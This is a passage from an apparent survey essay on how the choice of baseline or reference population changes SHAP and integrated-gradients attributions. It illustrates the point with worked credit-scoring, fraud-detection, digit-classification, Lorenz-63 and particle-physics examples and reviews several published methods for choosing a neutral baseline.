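The case for using data assumes that the records show what is usual, but what is usual depends on whom the records cover. Suppose the lender also has a file of first-time applicants with incomes and debts of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The model and the applicant are the same as before.

| Reference population | Average score | Income | Debts | Sum of attributions |
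|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 11 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| First-time applicants | 2 | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Both groups together | 6.5 | +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

Her income counts against her when she is compared with established customers, and strongly in her favour when she is compared with first-time applicants. If the lender starts with the file of established customers and later adds the file of first-time applicants without retraining the model, the attribution of her income changes from −3 to +1.5, though her score is still 6 and she is still two points short of the pass mark. With only first-time applicants as the reference, the attributions explaining her rejection even add up to a positive number.

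*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the choice of background distribution as "arbitrary" and gives an example like the following. When a rejected applicant is compared with the training set, one of their features appears to protect against rejection. This doesn't help someone who wants to know what to change, even if it is true.

One reply is that each row of the table is a correct answer to a different question. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking why an older man has a certain risk of death compared with other older men, which calls for a background of older men. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes the whole training set as the natural choice but also lets a clustering algorithm find narrower comparison groups. This is a good defence of the method, but it weakens the argument that the data determine what is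 neutral, because somebody has to decide whose data to use.

A narrower complaint is that attributions can depend on cases unrelated to the one being explained. *VARSHAP* (2025) computed SHAP attributions for one fixed point under two datasets that differed in a distant group of cases, and the attributions varied significantly. The same happened when the true functions replaced the trained networks, so training errors were not the cause. *VARSHAP* treats this as a flaw in SHAP, but it is unavoidable for any method whose attributions add up to a difference from the population average, because that average includes the distant cases.

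Restricting the reference distribution to similar cases also has a drawback, because it can give zero attribution to features the model uses. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) calculated Shapley values for the same input and functions under several baseline distributions and found them "far from interchangeable". A distribution centred on the input gave nonzero attributions only for functions that were strongly nonlinear or strongly even, responding the same way to equal steps up and down, as the blood-sugar score does around 5. For the lender's linear model, customers spread evenly around the applicant would have her income and debts on average, so both attributions would be zero.

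### How much a random sample matters

Even when everyone agrees on the population, software usually takes only a sample of it. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), an analysis of stray signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, uses 250 randomly chosen observations. This is a typical number, within the range of 100 to 1,000 that the SHAP documentation describes as generally adequate.

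Whether a random sample of rows is large enough to serve as the baseline depends on how close an attribution is to zero or to the attributions of other features. Suppose incomes in a large database average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 3, and the model gives income a weight of 3. If the baseline uses every row, the applicant's income of 4 gets an attribution of 3 × (4 − 3.9) = +0.3. The average income in a random sample of 100 rows typically misses the true average by about 0.3. In roughly 37 per cent of such samples it exceeds 4, which gives her income a negative attribution. With 1,000 rows this still happens about 15 per cent of the time.

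Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured such fluctuations in a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 patient admissions. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions for age from 153 to 11, close to the tenfold reduction expected from sampling theory. The ranking of variables remained less stable. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, a score for whether neighbouring variables kept their exact order rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, while a looser score for whether variables stayed in the same quarter of the ranking rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The most and least important variables were the most stable. Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest background that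 is practical, though they tested only one dataset and one network.

Hwang and colleagues looked at individual decisions, where a change in ranking matters more to the person concerned. They kept the trained model fixed, drew five backgrounds of 100 rows each and compared the resulting explanations in pairs. In one German credit case, the three main reasons for refusing a loan were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in the second. For a neural network trained on a larger credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs. On two small datasets, the leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Explanations were not reliably stable even for confident predictions.

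The attributions changed little in these experiments, so small changes probably reordered features whose attributions were nearly equal. Hwang and colleagues also caution that they could not fully control the randomness in the choice of feature combinations. This probably matters less in the larger credit dataset, because its ten features allow only 1,024 combinations, which was their limit.

A common way to get steadier results is to replace the random sample with cluster centres, weighted by cluster size. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the larger credit dataset it produced attributions three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data as random samples did. For a decision tree, 89 per cent of the cluster-based explanations differed from the full-data explanation in their top three features by more than a threshold derived from randomised rankings,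 compared with 6 per cent for random samples. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a change of target rather than an error, because a summarised background defines a different value function. An applicant may get the same three reasons every time even though a comparison with the lender's actual customers would not support them.

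## Baselines defined by the model's output

In the comparison with first-time applicants, the rejected applicant had a total of +4, which is an odd explanation for a rejection. Some writers avoid such results by choosing a baseline based on the model's output for it. They consider an input neutral only if that output is neutral, regardless of how the input looks or how common it is.

The best argument for this view comes from completeness. Attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. People tend to read a positive total as pointing to approval and a negative total as pointing to rejection, which is correct for every applicant only if the baseline's output is at the pass mark. The model's output for the blank form is far below the pass mark, so with that baseline a rejected applicant can still have a positive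 total. Izzo and colleagues similarly object that averaging over the dataset doesn't let the user set the reference output.

Defining the baseline by a neutral output also ties it to the model being explained. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes baselines that are uninformative to humans, to the data and to the model, and finds hardly any proposals for the last kind. In Tan's example, a classifier tells black images from white ones. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is the clearest possible evidence for the black class. Storing photographs as negatives doesn't change the outputs, so the same photographs remain neutral.

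### Three neutral outputs

Writers who accept this argument still disagree about which output is neutral. For Izzo and colleagues it is the decision threshold, which in the lender's case is the pass mark. Tan looks for the point at which a classifier is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its class probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a self-published paper, takes the model's average output over the data, so that the attributions explain why a case differs from the typical prediction.

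Suppose a bank's fraud detector gives a card payment a 20 per cent probability of fraud. About 2 per cent of payments are fraudulent, and the bank blocks any payment rated above 50 per cent. On the logit scale, the payment's score is 2.51 above the base rate and 1.39 below the threshold. Attributions that start from the base rate add up to +2.51 and explain why the payment looks suspicious, while those that start from the threshold add up to −1.39 and explain why the bank let it through.

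With two classes, the point of maximum uncertainty is also 50 per cent, the same as the threshold in this case. The two differ if the bank moves its threshold. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the bank minimises its expected losses by blocking every payment with a fraud probability above 10 per cent. The payment is then 0.81 above the threshold, but still 1.39 below the point of maximum uncertainty.

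The point of maximum uncertainty can also change with the list of classes. Suppose the engineers divide fraud into stolen cards and hijacked accounts. An even split over the three classes gives fraud a probability of two thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about the payment.

| Neutral output | Probability of fraud | Logit | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | −3.89 | +2.51 |
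| Threshold of 50% | 50% | 0 | −1.39 |
| Threshold of 10% | 10% | −2.20 | +0.81 |
| Even split, two classes | 50% | 0 | −1.39 |
| Even split, three classes | 67% | +0.69 | −2.08 |

The average output is also ambiguous, because a classifier's outputs can be averaged as probabilities or as logits. Hentschel averages logits. Suppose the detector gives 90 per cent of payments a probability of 0.1 per cent and the rest 19.1 per cent. The average probability is 2 per cent, but the average logit is −6.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.17 per cent. Using the average logit as the neutral output nearly doubles the total to explain, from +2.51 to +4.97.

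The base rate represents having no information about a particular payment, while the even split represents having no preference between the classes. The two are the same only when the classes are equally common. Someone who knew only that a payment had taken place would put the chance of fraud at 2 per cent and would find a rating of 50 per cent alarming. Yet by Tan's measure the base rate is close to certainty, with an entropy of 0.10 when the maximum for two classes is 0.69.

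Izzo and colleagues also argue from information theory. The logit is the difference in Shannon information between the two classes, and they call the model uninformative where that difference is zero. This argument supports a neutral value of 50 per cent regardless of the decision threshold, so it fits Tan's definition better than their own.

### One neutral output, many inputs

Choosing a neutral output does not determine the baseline, because different inputs can produce the same output. In the credit model, an applicant with income 4 and debts 2 scores 8, and so does one with income 6 and debts 5. Compared with (4, 2), the rejected applicant's income gets an attribution of 0 and her debts get −2. Compared with (6, 5), her income gets −6 and her debts get +4. Both pairs add up to −2, her distance from the pass mark, but her debts account for the whole shortfall under the first baseline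 and count in her favour under the second.

Infinitely many other combinations of income and debts also score exactly 8. Images leave even more freedom, because a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 values, and requiring equal probabilities for all ten classes imposes only nine conditions on them. Defining neutrality by the output therefore requires a second rule for choosing among the inputs that qualify.

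### Matching percentiles

The rule of Izzo and colleagues is that a baseline should rank equally well on every feature. For a given percentage p, they take the p-th percentile of each feature that raises the output and the (100 − p)-th percentile of each feature that lowers it. This leaves a single number to search over. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly between 1 and 9 and debts spread evenly between 0 and 4, independently of each other. The search then runs as follows:

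1. Start at p = 0, with the lowest income and the highest debts. The form (1, 4) scores −5, the worst possible result.
2. Raise p in small steps. At 25 per cent the form is (3, 3) and scores 3.
3. Stop when the score is close enough to 8. This happens at about 41 per cent, with the form (4.25, 2.375).

With this baseline, income gets −0.75 and debts get −1.25. The search must succeed in a model like this one, because the score rises continuously from its lowest possible value to its highest and so passes through 8. The proof by Izzo and colleagues assumes continuous features and a single-layer network, in which increasing a given feature either always raises the output or always lowers it.

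For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output. They find values of the last hidden layer that produce the neutral output, then treat each of those values as the neutral output of a separate small network, and continue until they reach the input. This gives a separate baseline for every route into the first hidden layer. A network with one output and two hidden layers of ten nodes each has 100 baselines, and adding a third such layer raises the number to 1,000. They acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

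The deep version also changes the baseline. It feeds a collection of baselines into an expanded copy of the network in which each route has its own inputs, and only the collection as a whole has to produce the neutral output. There may be no single loan form that the lender could call neutral.

They compared their baseline with zeros, feature averages, random draws from the data and the observation farthest from the one being explained. They used 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and a set of credit card records with 23 features. From the credit card records, they drew a small sample balanced between clients who defaulted and clients who did not. They took a probability of 0.5 as the neutral output.

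One test removed features and tracked the size of the logit. It fell steadily to zero on all the data only with the neutral baseline. If removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value, the logit must end at zero with this baseline, because the baseline is defined to have a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of zero. The only finding would then be that the logit fell steadily.

In the other test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. Random draws from the data did best on the artificial datasets and the neutral baseline did best on the credit records, and the researchers conclude that the two baselines rank features equally well. Their sample of clients also can't be used to distinguish between definitions of neutrality, because with equal numbers in both classes, the base rate,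 the threshold and the point of maximum uncertainty are all 50 per cent.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also place the baseline on the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. They add that the baseline should lie within the range of the data and be the boundary point closest to the input being explained.

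The search moves back and forth between the two classes. At each step, the algorithm picks a random training example from the class opposite the current point's and moves the point part of the way towards it. The share of the distance covered equals the gap between the current point's predicted probability and 0.5, so the steps become shorter near the boundary. An optional factor shrinks later steps further to prevent endless loops.

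In the lender's model, with a logit equal to the score minus 8, the rejected applicant has an approval probability of 0.12. Suppose the algorithm picks the customer with income 7 and debts 3, who passes. It moves 38 per cent of the way towards him, to (5.14, 3), where the probability is 0.81. If it then picks a first-time applicant with income 2 and debts 2, who fails, it moves 31 per cent of the way from there towards that applicant, to (4.18, 2.69), where the probability is 0.30. It continues until the probability is close enough to 0.5. Repeated runs with other random examples give more boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest the rejected applicant.

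The baseline is the nearest point because a line from a distant one may cross the boundary several times. Integrated gradients then adds up slopes from parts of the boundary that have little to do with the input. Morasso and colleagues also favour the nearest point because all attributions then support the predicted class, which they think makes the signs easier to interpret.

In the credit model, the boundary point nearest the applicant is (4.46, 2.69), which gives her income −1.38 and her debts −0.62. For a linear model, the nearest point always divides the total in proportion to the squares of the coefficients, here 9 to 4. Every rejected applicant with a score of 6 would therefore get the same two numbers, including one who had a very high income and was rejected only because of enormous debts. That applicant's high income could never count in her favour, a weakness this baseline shares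 with the plain gradient.

The nearest point also depends on the units. If the database records income in units a tenth as large, income's coefficient becomes 0.3 and its share of the total drops from 69 per cent to 2 per cent. The attributions therefore violate Sundararajan and Najmi's requirement that changing the units should not change the attributions.

Morasso and colleagues mainly tested whether the search finds the boundary. They used artificial data with two classes, including a pair of interlocking spirals and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. On the two datasets with two features, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a program that computes it exactly. In the simulated images, using the nearest boundary point as the baseline gave only positive attributions, while a random baseline gave both positive and negative ones. The linear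 example suggests that this difference comes from the rule for choosing the baseline, so it is not independent evidence that the attributions are better.

### Real inputs with near-neutral outputs

Hentschel avoids choosing a single point by keeping many real inputs whose outputs are close to neutral. These form a reference distribution, as in expected gradients, but one restricted by output. The procedure has three steps:

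1. Run the model on the training data and subtract the neutral output from each result.
2. Give each case a weight that falls as this gap grows. With a Gaussian weight of width 1 and a neutral score of 8, a customer who scores 8.5 counts 0.88 and one who scores 11 counts 0.01.
3. SHAP software accepts only equally weighted rows, so keep a fixed number of cases nearest the neutral output instead. Then shift the range of accepted outputs up or down until their average is as close to neutral as possible.

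Hentschel prefers the average output as the neutral value but also allows a decision threshold. Suppose the lender uses the pass mark of 8, with the same evenly spread applicants as before. Applicants who score 8 have incomes from 2⅔ to 5⅓ and debts from 0 to 4, with an average income of 4 and average debts of 2. Relative to these averages, the rejected applicant's income gets 0 and her debts get −2.

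| Baseline with a score of 8 | Income, debts | Credit to income | Credit to debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | (6, 5) | −6 | +4 |
| Matched percentiles | (4.25, 2.375) | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Nearest boundary point | (4.46, 2.69) | −1.38 | −0.62 |
| Average of real applicants | (4, 2) | 0 | −2 |

Drawing baselines from real applicants rules out (6, 5), since nobody in these data has debts of 5. It still allows an applicant with income 5⅓ and debts 4, who gives attributions of −4 and +2. Hentschel handles this by averaging over all such applicants, so the result depends on how common each kind of applicant is near the pass mark.

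A worked example in the paper shows why the average input isn't enough. The model is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and both features vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2, because the variance of x₁ adds 1 and the squared distance between its mean and 1 adds another 1. Since x₂ averages 0, the average output is also 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is only 1. Attributions from that baseline therefore explain f(x) − 1, when the user wanted to explain f(x) − 2, the difference from the average output.

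Because the function is a sum of one term per feature, a feature's attribution is its term minus that term's average over the baselines. Hentschel computed these attributions for many inputs and averaged them.

| Baseline | Average output at baseline | Average credit to x₁ | Average credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | +1.07 | 0.00 |
| Single neutral point | 2.00 | +1.68 | −1.62 |
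| 100 random inputs | 2.17 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 101 near-neutral real inputs | 2.00 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

The exact values for the average input are 1 and 0, which suggests that the whole x₁ column is about 0.07 too high. The pattern in the last row arises because near-neutral inputs tend to have a high x₂, so an ordinary x₂ is low by comparison. A typical x₁ near 0 contributes 1, so an input needs an x₂ of about 1 to reach the neutral output of 2.

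The single neutral point represents the approach of Izzo and colleagues, and Hentschel criticises it for lying far from most of the data. The reported figures fit the point (1.62, 1.62), where both features are at about their 95th percentile. The point (−0.62, −0.62) also has an output of 2, with both features at about their 27th percentile, and a search that started from the lowest percentile would reach it first. With this baseline, the average credit would be about −0.62 for x₁ and +0.62 for x₂, opposite in sign to the credits from (1.62, 1.62). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Izzo and colleagues, because their proof doesn't cover this function, which falls and then rises as x₁ increases. It does support Hentschel's broader complaint that a single neutral point is arbitrary.

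With the full dataset as the reference, both averages would be zero, which Hentschel regards as a loss of structure. One could equally call the zeros correct, since a population doesn't differ from itself on average, and attributions for individual inputs still vary.

Hentschel also tested the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. A network trained on 70 per cent of them classified 98 per cent of the rest correctly. To define the neutral output, Hentschel subtracted each image's mean logit from its ten class logits, then averaged the results for each class over the training data. Hentschel then measured how far each baseline's output was from neutral, allowing for the spread of the outputs. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random training images and 0.16 for 100 images selected by the method.

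Repeated random samples of 100 images gave attributions that differed by about 10 per cent of their typical size, and any two samples shared about 92 per cent of the ten most important pixels. Hentschel's method selects the same images every time, which removes this variation. Both results are advantages over random samples, not over the whole dataset. The complete training set has a distance of zero by definition, though it takes longer to compute with, and neither it nor a black image varies. The experiment shows that the method produces a stable background close to its target, but it doesn't test whether the attributions describe the network more accurately.

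### Searching for maximum uncertainty

Tan computes a baseline from the network alone, starting from some image and repeatedly changing its pixels in the direction that raises the entropy of the class probabilities, until the entropy can't be raised further. One such image serves as the baseline for every explanation of that network. Tan also tries a version in which all pixels must have the same value, which leaves a single number to find.

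Tan tested the idea on small tabular datasets built so that only certain features determined the label, which meant the correct attributions were known. A network learned the datasets perfectly, and Tan ran integrated gradients with every possible constant baseline. The attributions were closest to the correct ones near the baseline with the highest entropy. The correct attributions for handwritten digits aren't known, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods as the reference. For two of the networks, the point of maximum entropy was far from zero. The baselines whose attributions best matched the vote were shifted in the same direction, but they didn't cluster exactly at the maximum.

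A larger comparison measured how much more uncertain the network became when the pixels with positive attributions were removed, with higher scores for larger increases. On a fully connected network, the unrestricted baseline averaged 0.321, compared with 0.272 for zeros and 0.274 for the average training image. On a convolutional network, the single-value version had the highest average, 0.542, while the unrestricted baseline averaged 0.511, below zeros at 0.531 and a blurred copy at 0.517. The test also favours Tan's proposal, because it replaces the removed pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline.

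Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, fix the neutral output without fixing a baseline input in advance. Their reference is a set of class probabilities, normally an even split. The method starts at the image under explanation and gradually changes it until the network's prediction approaches that split:

1. Compute the network's class probabilities for the image.
2. Plot a route from these probabilities to the even split, with a series of intermediate targets. The route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a fraud detector, the halfway target between 2 and 50 per cent is 20 per cent, whereas a simple average would be 26.
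3. Change the image a little so that its prediction moves towards the next target. Limits on each step keep the change small, both in the prediction and in the pixels, and a smoothing term discourages speckled patterns.
4. At each step, multiply every pixel's change by the slope of the class logit, add up the results and reverse the sign at the end.

Although the route through the probabilities is unique, the route through the images depends on the smoothing, the step limits and the way the pixels represent the picture, so these settings now determine which neutral input is chosen. The baseline also differs from image to image. Completeness holds relative to the image that the method actually reaches. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the model's prediction for that image may fall short of the even split, in which case the attributions add up to a difference from an output that isn't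 neutral.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested their method on ImageNet photographs with six networks and compared it with ten others. On a score for how closely attributions track the network's confidence as pixels are restored, their method had the highest average on five of the six networks. For ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for the blurring method of Xu and colleagues. On a simpler test of whether restoring the most important pixels quickly recovers the prediction, blurring scored 0.563 and their method 0.492. They suggest that blurring may benefit because the test uses blurred images.

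These results don't isolate the effect of a neutral output, because the method also changes the path and adds smoothing. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed the smoothing but kept the even split as the target, the scores fell, so the smoothing accounts for part of the improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much the even split contributes.

### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

None of the three neutral outputs can be determined from the model alone. The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, the average depends on whose cases are in the data, and the even split depends on how someone divided up the classes. If the lender raises its pass mark from 8 to 10 without changing the model, the average applicant at the pass mark has an income of 4⅔ instead of 4. The attribution to the rejected applicant's income then changes from 0 to −2, though her score is still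 6. Izzo and colleagues consider this dependence on use a merit, since the attributions then refer to the decision the lender actually makes. But two lenders with the same model can then give her different explanations of the same score.

Some models also lack one or more of the neutral outputs. A model that predicts house prices has an average output but no classes to assign equal probabilities, and it may have no threshold. A digit classifier has no single decision boundary, because each of the 45 pairs of digits can have its own. Hentschel therefore treats "why a 5 rather than a 9?" and "why a 5 rather than a 4?" as separate questions, each with its own background.

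A more basic difficulty is that a neutral output can come from balanced evidence as well as from missing evidence. Suppose a classifier subtracts the evidence for a dog from the evidence for a cat. An empty lawn has no evidence for either and scores 0. A photograph with a cat and a dog, each contributing 3, also scores 0, although it is not blank. A photograph of the cat alone scores 3. The cat gets all the credit for that score if the baseline is the lawn, but none if the baseline is the photograph of both animals, in which case the absence of the dog gets +3.

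Using real inputs as baselines doesn't remove this problem. The 100 digits that Hentschel's method selects probably include ambiguous ones, such as a figure halfway between a 4 and a 9, because the network is confident about most of the others. Such a digit has plenty of ink that the network uses as evidence. Requiring each part of the baseline to be uninformative on its own would prevent evidence from cancelling out, but checking this means measuring how much each part contributes to the output, and an attribution method needs a baseline to do that.

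## The view that the question decides the baseline

This circularity is another reason to doubt that anyone will find an inherently neutral baseline. Chen and colleagues concede that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist, and some researchers have stopped looking for one. In their view, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the baseline is the "that". The rejected loan applicant may want to know why she scored 6 rather than the average applicant's 11, or rather than the 8 she needed. Neither number is more neutral than the other. The decision threshold, which Izzo and colleagues treat as a neutral output, is simply the right reference point for someone who asks why the lender refused her.

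### Explanation by contrast

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces this idea through Tim Miller's 2019 overview of research in the social sciences to work by the philosopher Peter Lipton in 1990. A commuter who asks why the 8.15 train was late usually wants to know what was different from the days when it was on time. A broken signal answers that question. The driver and the rails also affected when the train arrived, but they were the same on the other days. If the 8.05 passed the same broken signal and arrived on time, someone who asks why the 8.15 was late when the 8.05 wasn't needs a different answer, perhaps that the 8.15 makes more stops.

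The same reasoning applies to the rule that gives a killer whale's black skin no credit when the baseline is black. On the contrastive view, the rule is correct but a black baseline is the wrong comparison, since few people want to know why a photograph shows a whale rather than a black rectangle.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* also gives a reason to take this research seriously. Many people feel it is wrong to make a decision about someone without explaining it, whether or not the explanation helps that person achieve anything. When an explanation is owed for that reason, there is no obvious way to measure its success, so what people accept as a good explanation becomes important evidence.

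*The Explanation Game*, by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, applied the idea to baselines. Taly had earlier co-written the paper that introduced integrated gradients, which recommended a baseline with a neutral prediction. Merrick and Taly instead allow any input as a reference, as long as readers interpret the attributions relative to it. They draw on psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986), who argued that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. The normal outcome need not be the average. If grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

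### From a question to a set of references

Their procedure has three steps, which they call formulate, approximate and explain:

1. Formulate a question that names the references. For the essay, these are all the submissions with an A−.
2. Draw references at random from that group and compute Shapley values with each one as the single baseline.
3. Summarise the resulting sets of attributions. An average will do if it comes with a margin of error and the attributions don't vary too much between references.

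Software can carry out the second step and much of the third, but somebody has to supply the question. Merrick and Taly want the references to be "consciously chosen by the explainee", the person who receives the explanation, but most software uses default references.

They use a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year to show what can go wrong otherwise. The person being explained has no capital gains, like over 90 per cent of people in the data. One existing method draws each missing value uniformly from the feature's whole range, so nearly every reference has capital gains. With these references, capital gains get an attribution of −0.79 on a probability scale, and no other feature gets more than 0.04 in either direction. The attributions correctly describe how this person differs from a population of investors, but nobody had asked for that comparison.

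The third step matters because a broad question can hide large effects. Another of their models predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and they explain a prediction of 210. When that prediction is compared with the whole dataset, the hour of the day gets an average attribution of only 3 rentals, while temperature gets 47. Yet the hour has the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Its average is small because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel. If someone asked why rentals were higher than at three in the morning, the hour would probably get a large attribution, because the question leaves out the busy hours that cancel it.

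The same individual comparisons also give the margin of error, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the attributions divided by the square root of the number of references. The 95 per cent interval for the hour's attribution was −36 to 15 rentals with 100 references and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders that refuse an application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, describe the rules as requiring only that the explanation be clear and well supported. The lender therefore has to decide which successful applicant, real or hypothetical, to compare her with.

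Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use an applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every feature as the baseline, but they themselves consider medians more reasonable. From the applicant's point of view, they favour the nearest point at which the model would accept her, possibly restricted to changes in the features she can control. The rejected applicant with income 4 and debts 3 gets a different explanation with each of these baselines. In the table, incomes range from 1 to 9 and debts from 0 to 4, as before.

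| Her question | Baseline (income, debts) | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't I get the best possible score? | (9, 0) | −15 | −6 |
| Why did I score less than a typical applicant? | (5, 2) | −3 | −2 |
| Why didn't I pass, given my income? | (4, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| Why didn't I pass, given my debts? | (4⅔, 3) | −2 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite causes, and both are correct. She would pass if she either paid off one unit of debt or earned two thirds of a unit more. If she can't change her income soon, the third row is more useful to her. The first row splits up a gap of 21 points, although she was only 2 points short.

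Nair and colleagues also mention two difficulties with the nearest acceptable point. The lender estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. The point also differs between applicants, which may make it hard for a lender to explain to many customers. Two people with the same income could compare their letters and find that the lender had held them to different standards.

Merrick and Taly tried two comparisons on a real loan dataset from Lending Club, an online lender. Their model gave a high-income borrower a 28 per cent risk of default, and they assumed a threshold that accepts 15 per cent of applications. When they compared her with all applicants, whose average risk was 14 per cent, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they compared her only with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 5 per cent, the same three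 features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more apt, because other rejected applications have no bearing on why hers was rejected.

The effect is moderate, though larger than the margins of error, which were below 0.001. The number of recently opened accounts had by far the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. The accepted group is also a demanding standard, because it contains everyone in the safest 15 per cent. A borrower who wants to know what kept her from barely qualifying needs a comparison with people near the threshold.

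### Physical states in weather and climate models

A lender can explain its model's decisions relative to the approval threshold. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a model that predicts a temperature has no class boundary or discrete decision to anchor an explanation. A meteorologist can instead compare today's weather with the long-term mean or with another physical state of interest.

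Higgs and colleagues study Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a highly simplified model of a fluid heated from below. The first equation is enough to show the effect of the choice:

dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)

Here x is the strength and direction of the circulation, and y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Suppose x is 4 and y is 6, so x is increasing at a rate of 20. Over a long period, the fluid circulates equally in both directions, so x and y each average zero. With this mean state as the baseline, the attributions are +60 for y and −40 for x. The equations also have a steady state in which the fluid keeps circulating in one direction, with x and y both at about 8.5. With that baseline, the attributions are about −25 for y and +45 for x.

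The rate of change is exactly zero at both baselines, so it can't be used to choose between them, and both give attributions that add up to 20. Compared with the mean state, the temperature difference speeds up the circulation, but compared with the steady state, it is too small to do that, and the circulation speeds up only because it is so weak to begin with. A meteorologist has to know whether the departure from the mean state or the departure from the steady state needs explaining.

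People may also choose a baseline without noticing. Higgs and colleagues subtracted the mean of each of the three variables from the data, then trained a neural network to forecast the variables a short time ahead. An input of zeros therefore represents the mean state. Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses a baseline of zeros, so it compares every state with the mean whether or not the user wants that comparison.

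They separated methods that measure sensitivity to small changes, attribution methods with a built-in baseline, and attribution methods whose baseline the user selects. For each group, they calculated a matching reference explanation directly from the equations, and they concluded that the groups answer different questions rather than approximating a single true explanation. Matching the question also makes errors easier to interpret. A disagreement between the network's attribution and the physical one may mean nothing if their baselines differ, but if the baselines are the same, it shows that the network responds to its inputs differently from the physical system. Higgs and colleagues found that such disagreements could be greatest where the forecasts were best, even though the network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data. These results concern a system with three variables,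 and few real forecasting problems have a known correct answer.

### Background events in particle physics

Physicists searching for a new particle usually know their question before they build a model. They want to distinguish the rare collisions that produce the particle, called signal events, from the far more common background events. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) therefore used background events as baselines in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*. They trained a classifier on about half a million simulated collisions to recognise the production of two hypothetical heavy quarks. They took about 20 events from each of ten background processes, ran integrated gradients on 5,000 signal events with each of these 200 baselines, and averaged the results.

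They reject a baseline of zeros partly because zero is a measurement here, as it is for pixels. An angle of zero, for example, is a particular direction. An event of all zeros also generally doesn't correspond to any physical object, so a physicist can't interpret a comparison with it.

To test the baselines, Bardhan and colleagues ranked the features by attribution and retrained the network on only the highest-ranked ones. With fewer than about 15 features, the networks were more accurate when the features were chosen using background events as the baseline rather than zeros. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. The top features chosen using zeros also did not include the momentum of a detected lepton (a light particle such as an electron) or the missing energy, both of which the researchers expected to be high in signal events.

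Other results were less clear. The masses of the particle jets barely separate signal from background, yet they ranked among the top five features both with a baseline of zeros and with a baseline of background events in which every process had equal weight. They ranked much lower when the processes were weighted by how often they occur. A separate test that removed features showed no clear pattern, probably because many features contained overlapping information.

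The retraining test measures how well the selected features separate signal from background, which is what the background baselines were chosen to reveal. The test is good evidence that a baseline should match the question, but it doesn't show that background events are neutral. A physicist who wanted to know why the network confuses two background processes would need a different baseline.

### Stating the comparison

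If the baseline is part of the question, readers can't interpret an attribution without knowing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make this a general requirement. They review 105 works and describe attribution methods by five choices, which are the reference ("Compared to what?"), the value function, the path from baseline to input, the way a method perturbs inputs, and the rule some methods use to pass credit back through a network. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report these assumptions along with the heat map or ranking. They compare their survey with ten earlier ones, none of which offers such a checklist.

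Reporting the baseline would prevent some misunderstandings. A reader who sees "income −3, compared with the average applicant" is less likely to conclude that a higher income would have been enough to get the loan. But a researcher can follow a checklist and accurately report a baseline of zeros even when comparing against zeros is irrelevant to what anyone wants to know.

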